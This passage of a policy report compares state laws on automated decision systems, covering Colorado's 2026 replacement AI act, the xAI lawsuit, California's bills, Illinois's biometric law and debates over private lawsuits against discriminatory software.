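| Notice before a decision | Direct notice | A prominent public notice is enough |
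| Explanation of an adverse decision | Principal reasons, the system's role, and types and sources of data | The decision and the system's role, within 30 days; types and sources of data on request |
| Correction of wrong data | Yes | Yes |
| Human review | If technically feasible | To the extent commercially reasonable |
| Presumption and affirmative defense | Yes | No |
| Right to cure | Only as part of the affirmative defense | 60 days after a notice from the attorney general, until 2030 |
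| Who can sue under the act | Attorney general | Attorney general |

The ACLU of Colorado had asked legislators to repeal the presumption and the defense. The legislature removed both, but it also removed the duty they had weakened, which the affiliate did not want.

The new act's coverage test is broader than New York City's. Two equally weighted software scores would not trigger the city's audit requirement, but both could be covered in Colorado because each affects the outcome. The new act also has no general exemption for small businesses. The coalition had criticized the 2024 act for exempting those with fewer than 50 employees. But the 2026 act has many other exclusions, including ones for fraud prevention and narrow procedural tasks. It exempts most health care providers from its main duties, except in employment decisions, and treats insurers as compliant if they are subject to a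 separate state law on insurance algorithms.

The new rights work best against factual mistakes. If the screening program matches a tenant to someone else's eviction record, she can find out where the data came from, correct it and ask for human review. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to overrule the decision and consider the relevant evidence, and may not simply default to the software's output. If the data is accurate but the program's scoring is biased, the right to correct data does not help her, because it does not cover scores or predictions. The act also does not require the landlord to test whether the program rejects Black applicants more often.

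The tenant could still sue under the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act. SB 26-189 lets a court divide fault between the program's developer and its deployer, in this case the landlord. If a court awarded her $100,000 and found the developer 70% at fault, the developer would owe $70,000 and the landlord $30,000. The developer is liable only if the landlord used the program in a way the developer intended, marketed or contracted for. SB 26-189 does not create joint and several liability, so unless other law provides for it, the tenant could not collect the developer's share from the landlord if the developer went bankrupt.

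Legislators changed parts of the working group's framework. They shortened its cure period from 90 days to 60 and set a date for the cure provision to expire. They also voided contract terms that make one company pay for the other's discrimination, which the framework had not done. A software company therefore cannot use its contract to pass its $70,000 share to the landlord.

The attorney general does not have to offer a cure period to a company that violated the act knowingly or repeatedly, or when a cure is not possible. From 2028, the attorney general must report to legislators each year on how many cure periods the office offered and how many companies missed them. Those figures will help legislators decide whether to let the cure period expire.

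### The hearing on May 5, 2026

The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) lists 12 witnesses in support, 10 who wanted amendments, one neutral and none opposed. Anaya Robinson testified in support for the ACLU of Colorado, as did representatives of a disability coalition, the state's hospitals and the Colorado Technology Association. Consumer Reports, the worker advocacy group Towards Justice and the union local CWA 7799 asked for amendments. The summary also lists Furman of the Colorado Chamber among those who wanted amendments, although press reports described her as a supporter.

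Robinson called the bill "an important step" toward helping people understand how automated systems affect them, according to Axios' *Colorado's new AI bill wins support from key players*. The ACLU of Colorado's recap of the session highlighted the disclosure requirement and the possibility of bringing developers into discrimination lawsuits, but did not mention the duties the state had dropped.

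The unions focused on those losses. The Sum & Substance's *Once-controversial AI regulatory bill gets unanimous backing in first committee* (2026) reports that CWA 7799's president, Jade Kelly, wanted to remove the right to cure because it took away one of workers' main protections against discrimination. An AFL-CIO spokesman said workers would be less protected without risk analyses and impact assessments. The Data & Society Research Institute asked for annual audits with reported results. The official record does not give the reasons of Consumer Reports or Towards Justice. Both had signed the 2024 coalition letter with the ACLU of Colorado. The bill left out the letter's requests for a ban on discriminatory systems, stronger impact assessments and private lawsuits.

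Jed Brown, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, asked for a private right of action because he expected far more violations than the attorney general's office could handle. The bill's budget supports his concern. It gave the office $46,190 for the 2026–27 fiscal year, on the assumption that the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. That year includes only the first six months of enforcement, so later budgets may be larger.

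Technology groups wanted changes in the other direction. TechNet, an industry association, said disclosing data sources could reveal proprietary information. The American Innovators Network wanted to make the right to cure permanent, arguing that small developers would need time to adjust.

The ACLU of Colorado had accepted a compromise that several of its former allies still wanted to strengthen. The likely alternative was to keep the existing act rather than pass the tougher law they had all requested in 2024. The governor and attorney general had criticized that act, the federal government was challenging it, and a court had suspended it a week earlier. Rodriguez told his colleagues that he was "not happy" with the final bill but that it was a start. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the Senate passed the bill 34 to 1 and the House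 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on May 14.

### The xAI lawsuit and the attorney general's rules

In April 2026 Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued to block the 2024 act. The Justice Department moved to join the case, arguing that the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. It objected that the act would require companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact while exempting some discrimination intended to advance diversity.

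On April 27 a magistrate judge suspended enforcement until the court ruled on xAI's planned request for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). xAI, the Justice Department and Weiser had all asked for the pause. The order did not decide whether the act was constitutional, as Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) explains.

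The replacement removed the duty that the Justice Department had attacked, but it did not end the case. Gibson (2026), in *xAI v. Weiser*, described the suit as ongoing on June 1 and listed attorneys only for xAI and the state, with none from the ACLU. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, warned that the challenge could delay the new law. On November 20, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still gave the law's effective date as January 1, 2027.

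The attorney general must adopt rules by the same day. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* dates the first draft to August 11 and the public hearing to October 26. The draft covers when software "materially influences" a decision, what companies must disclose afterwards, and what counts as meaningful human review. These definitions will determine how much the new rights protect people. Under a loose standard for human review, for example, an employee could approve the software's recommendation after a quick look.

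At the hearing, the privacy group EPIC testified that many of the draft rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility. The US Chamber of Commerce thought the rules went too far. Its *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the date companies' obligations begin.

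Weiser's office had said only that it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw objected that such a statement does not bind future enforcement decisions. Term limits require Weiser to leave office in January 2027, within days of the law taking effect, so his successor will decide which violations to pursue.

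## Who can enforce the law: California, Connecticut and Rhode Island

Under Colorado's 2026 act, only the attorney general can bring a case over a missing notice or explanation. Several ACLU affiliates have asked legislators for a private right of action as well, so that the person who should have received the notice can sue. A 2023 California bill included this right, but its two successors did not. A 2025 Rhode Island bill expressly ruled it out.

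### What an enforcement clause decides

Suppose a law requires employers to tell applicants when software will score them, and an employer scores 1,000 applicants without telling any of them. If only public officials can enforce the law, it goes unenforced unless an official learns of the violation and has time to pursue it. If the law includes a private right of action, any of the 1,000 applicants can sue.

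The clause also determines what an applicant has to prove. Some of the 1,000 applicants got the job, and the missing notice did not harm them. They can sue if a violation alone is enough, but not if the law requires them to show harm.

Compensatory damages repay a loss that the plaintiff proves, while statutory damages are an amount the law sets. A lawyer will rarely do $50,000 of work to recover $1,000, so small claims often depend on whether a losing company must pay the plaintiff's legal fees.

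Finally, legislators decide whether a new law leaves existing civil rights claims untouched or lets a company use its compliance with that law as a defense against them.

### The Illinois biometric law

The ACLU of Colorado's model for enforcement is Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which requires companies to give written notice and get written consent before they collect a fingerprint, face scan or similar identifier. A person "aggrieved" by a violation can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted recklessly or intentionally, or for actual losses if they are higher. She can also recover legal fees.

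In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags*, a mother sued after an amusement park took her 14-year-old son's thumbprint for a season pass, allegedly without written consent. Six Flags argued that he was not "aggrieved" because he had suffered no injury beyond the violation itself. The Illinois Supreme Court disagreed in 2019, holding that people do not need to show actual harm to sue. The ACLU of Colorado called this "a model for strong enforcement" when writing about Colorado's privacy and biometric rules, and noted that private plaintiffs had brought hundreds of cases. It also wanted stronger enforcement of the state's AI act, but did not propose copying the Illinois damages.

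Those damages became a problem for employers that used fingerprint time clocks. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the same court held that every scan without consent was a separate violation. A worker who scanned her finger twice a shift for 250 shifts would have 500 claims, worth up to $500,000 at the negligence rate. White Castle estimated that its liability could exceed $17 billion. In 2024 Illinois legislators limited each person to one recovery for repeated collection of the same identifier by the same method, which would reduce the worker's $500,000 to $1,000.

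After the amendment, people can still sue without proving harm. Legislators can therefore limit damages while letting individuals sue. A law on automated decision systems (ADS) could allow only one award per applicant. If the award were $1,000, the employer in the earlier example would owe at most $1 million.

The Illinois model suits some duties better than others. It is usually easy to establish whether a company got written consent, or whether an employer sent a notice or published an audit. It is much harder to prove that software discriminates, and a right to sue does not simplify the statistics involved.

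### California's three bills

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 331 in 2023. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 331* (2023), the bill would have let people sue developers and deployers over any violation from January 2026. Successful plaintiffs could have recovered compensatory damages and legal fees, but not statutory damages. An applicant who was not given a required notice but lost nothing as a result could therefore have won a court order but probably no money.

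Anyone seeking an injunction, a court order to stop or correct a practice, first had to give the company 45 days' notice. A company that swore it had fixed the problem could block the injunction but not a claim for damages.

A coalition of 19 business associations, led by the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that AB 331 did not define a violation, so a company that left something out of an impact assessment might have committed one violation or one for every person its software had affected. White Castle faced the same uncertainty over fingerprint scans. The bill died in the Assembly Appropriations Committee.

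Bauer-Kahan's next bill, AB 2930, dropped the private right of action but let the attorney general, local prosecutors and the state's Civil Rights Department sue. Microsoft and Workday supported the bill in April 2024, although many business groups still opposed it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2930* (2024) identified two weaknesses in its enforcement. The bill had no provision for the department to share impact assessments with prosecutors, who would need them as evidence. Bauer-Kahan amended it to allow sharing. The department also lacked the staff to hold hearings on the administrative fines the bill created.

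By July, the bill gave the state's privacy agency the power to impose those fines. The final version covered only employment and left enforcement to the Civil Rights Department. The bill died without a vote on the Senate floor.

AB 1018, which Bauer-Kahan introduced in 2025, again relied on public enforcers and added the state's Labor Commissioner for employment cases. AB 2930 had limited its $25,000 penalty to violations involving discrimination, but AB 1018 allowed up to $25,000 for any violation. If an employer sent 1,000 defective notices based on a single faulty template, the maximum penalty would be $25 million if each notice counted as a violation, or $25,000 if the template counted once. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1018* (2025) conceded that the bill might need to define a violation more clearly.

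| | AB 331 (April 2023) | AB 2930 (July 2024) | AB 1018 (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could sue | Individuals | Attorney general, local prosecutors, Civil Rights Department | The same, plus the Labor Commissioner for employment |
| Money | Compensatory damages | $25,000 penalty per violation involving discrimination | Penalty of up to $25,000 per violation |
| Legal fees for the winning plaintiff | Yes | Yes | Yes |
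| Time to cure | 45 days, for injunctions | 45 days, for injunctions | None |
| ACLU California Action's recorded position | None | Opposed | None |

Public enforcement also changes who benefits from a successful case. AB 2930 and AB 1018 provided for court orders, legal fees and civil penalties, but not compensation for the people a discriminatory system had turned away.

Those people would have kept their claims under older civil rights laws. AB 1018 would also have made a company's compliance "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such claims. An employer could have shown a court that it had tested its software, but unlike under Colorado's 2024 act, the testing would not have created a presumption in its favor. The Chamber's coalition wanted legislators to delete the clause because it thought the bill changed the definition of discrimination. The Assembly committee replied that the clause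 only confirmed how the older laws already worked.

ACLU California Action lobbies in Sacramento for the ACLU's three California affiliates. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2930* (2024) lists it among the bill's opponents that July, along with Google, bankers' associations and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The committee did not record ACLU California Action's reasons, so the group's opposition is not evidence that it objected to the loss of private lawsuits. Consumer Reports and the Center for Democracy and Technology supported the bill. The Assembly committee's analyses of all three bills, and the Senate committee's 2025 analysis of AB 1018, list no position from ACLU California Action.

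### What California enacted in 2026

Bauer-Kahan had already weakened AB 1018 by July 2025. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1018* (2025), she agreed to remove the right to opt out, replace individual pre-decision notices with a general notice, and drop independent audits for deployers. Audits for developers would not begin until 2030. She also agreed to reduce the number of local prosecutors who could enforce the bill.

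The bill did not pass that year and carried over into 2026. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) does not list it among the employment bills that passed the legislature, and *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) does not list it among the AI bills that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30. Its absence from both lists is strong evidence that it did not become law, although neither list records a final vote. Alajaji (2026), in *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento*, notes that 2026 was the second year of a two-year session. Unfinished bills do not carry over into the next session, so supporters would need to introduce a new one.

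A narrower effort on workplace decisions succeeded on the second attempt. SB 7, a 2025 bill by Senator Jerry McNerney, would have required employers to give workers at least 30 days' notice before using an automated decision system (ADS), and to let them correct data and appeal decisions. Newsom vetoed it, but in 2026 he signed a different version, SB 947, which bars employers from relying solely on an ADS to discipline or fire a worker. If an employer relies primarily on an ADS, a person must corroborate its output. The employer must also tell the worker about the system and, on request, describe the data it used.

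WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) found that only one bill from the session, SB 1119, created a private right of action. The bill regulates companion chatbots and allows a child who suffers "an actual harm", or the child's parent, to sue. Government agencies enforce the others, including SB 947. Legislators also removed an existing right to sue under part of the state's wiretapping law. They were evidently willing to allow private lawsuits by a sympathetic group that could show harm, a much narrower right than the one in *Rosenbach*.

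### Rhode Island and Connecticut

Rhode Island's S 627 expressly barred private lawsuits. The ACLU of Rhode Island's *Testimony on 25-S 627* (2025) supported the bill's goal but said that a private right of action would be its "most important remedy". It argued that the threat of private lawsuits would give companies a stronger reason to comply, and that relying on the attorney general would limit enforcement to what that office could afford.

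Senator Zurier worried that courts would struggle with such a technical subject. The affiliate replied that judges would already have to hear the attorney general's cases, and that they handle antitrust and medical malpractice disputes with the help of expert witnesses. The affiliate answered the concern about judges' competence well but did not address how many cases they might receive.

The affiliate also questioned whether the attorney general would learn of violations in time, because S 627 required developers to report discrimination only after it had affected 1,000 people. Senator DiPalma compared this to the state's data breach law, under which a company must notify the attorney general once a breach affects more than 500 people. But a company can count the records exposed in a breach, whereas a developer would have to establish that its system had discriminated against 1,000 people,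 many of whom might never know. The data breach law also requires companies to notify affected people directly, however few there are.

S 627 also gave developers a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care if they met certain requirements. The affiliate wanted to remove the presumption because most of those requirements involved reporting risks rather than fixing them. A developer could document a discriminatory result, report an attempt to reduce it, and keep the presumption. Even with a private right of action, an applicant would have had to overcome that presumption in court.

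In Connecticut, the affiliate's position on SB 2 was less clear. In a February 2025 call for public testimony, the ACLU of Connecticut (2025) supported the bill as "a welcome step" but asked legislators to strengthen its protections against discrimination. In a coalition statement that the affiliate published for the same hearing, however, the groups said they could not support the bill without changes. They asked for a ban on selling or using discriminatory systems, a duty to fix harms that impact assessments revealed, and a "right to redress". They did not specify whether that right meant a private right of action.

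Connecticut's Senate passed SB 2 in 2025, but the House never voted on it. The state has since enacted a framework for independent AI audits, according to WilmerHale. Audits could meet part of the coalition's request for better testing, but they do not by themselves give an injured person redress.

### The arguments over private lawsuits

The affiliates' most practical argument is that agencies lack capacity. California's Civil Rights Department could not staff the hearings AB 2930 called for, New York City's agency missed most of the potential violations that state auditors found, and Colorado budgeted for less than half of one employee. Private lawyers can take cases that officials have no time for, and the chance to recover their fees gives them a reason to.

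Affiliates also argue that existing claims are too hard to bring. The ACLU of Oregon, writing in support of a federal bill, points out that companies may refuse to disclose an algorithm by calling it a trade secret, which makes it harder to produce the statistics that a disparate impact claim requires. Some civil rights laws do not allow disparate impact claims. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act, which covers businesses' treatment of customers, prohibits only intentional discrimination, although a disparate impact can help prove intent.

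A private right of action would not supply the missing data. An applicant who wants to challenge the software itself might benefit more from a right to see the company's test results than from another right to sue.

Business groups want one enforcer, preferably the attorney general, so that the law means the same thing across the state. Judges could disagree about what an impact assessment must contain, at least until an appeals court settled the question. But employers already face this uncertainty in discrimination law, which private plaintiffs have enforced for decades. The Chamber's coalition also objected to AB 1018's long list of public enforcers, so removing private lawsuits would not fully address this concern.

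Another objection is that companies may test less, or describe their results vaguely, if plaintiffs can use the assessments as evidence. California's legislators responded by exempting assessments from public records requests in the later bills. They also wrote AB 1018 so that a developer would report whether its system was likely to affect groups differently, without having to judge whether the difference was unlawful. The Assembly committee still expected these records to help people who sued under existing laws, which is what companies feared. Legislators cannot entirely remove this conflict, because companies take the greatest risk when they record the evidence that would help plaintiffs most.

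The cost of litigation is the business groups' strongest argument. The Chamber's coalition told the Senate committee that a private right of action would have been "highly problematic and chilling of innovation" while the law and technology were still changing. Illinois's experience supports this argument, but its 2024 amendment also shows that legislators can fix the formula for damages. They could also give companies time to correct minor errors before anyone can sue.

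Google argued that California did not need a separate enforcement system, because anything that is illegal without AI is also illegal with it. It suggested clarifying existing civil rights laws where necessary. That would help an applicant who already has evidence of discrimination more than one who does not know that software was involved.

### One applicant in three places

A program might rank a Black applicant for an office job near the bottom of the list, and a recruiter who relies entirely on the ranking would never open her application.

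In New York City, Local Law 144 covers the program because the recruiter relied on it alone. The applicant should be able to find a notice and a summary of the bias audit on the employer's website. If they are missing, she can complain to the city, but her clearest basis for a lawsuit is a discrimination claim under existing laws. A low impact ratio for Black applicants would give her lawyer a starting point, although the published figure may combine several employers' data. The city's law does not entitle her to learn why the employer rejected her.

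A Black woman who applies for a job in Colorado after the new act takes effect in January 2027 can get an explanation, correct her data and ask for a human review. The act does not entitle her to figures on how the hiring program treats other Black applicants. Only the attorney general can enforce the employer's duties under the act, usually after giving the employer 60 days to fix a violation. The applicant herself can sue under the state's older anti-discrimination law, and the court can divide fault between the employer and the developer.

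California's SB 947 does not help a job applicant ranked by software, because it covers discipline and firing, not hiring. Her main remedy is the state's Fair Employment and Housing Act, which lets applicants sue over disparate impact as well as intentional discrimination. The Civil Rights Department has issued rules clarifying how the act applies to automated decisions. Businesses covered by the state's consumer privacy law face separate rules on automated decisions. The 2024 draft of those rules called for advance notice, an opt-out and information about the system. If the employer falls outside the privacy rules, she may have to find a lawyer and file a case before she learns that software ranked her.
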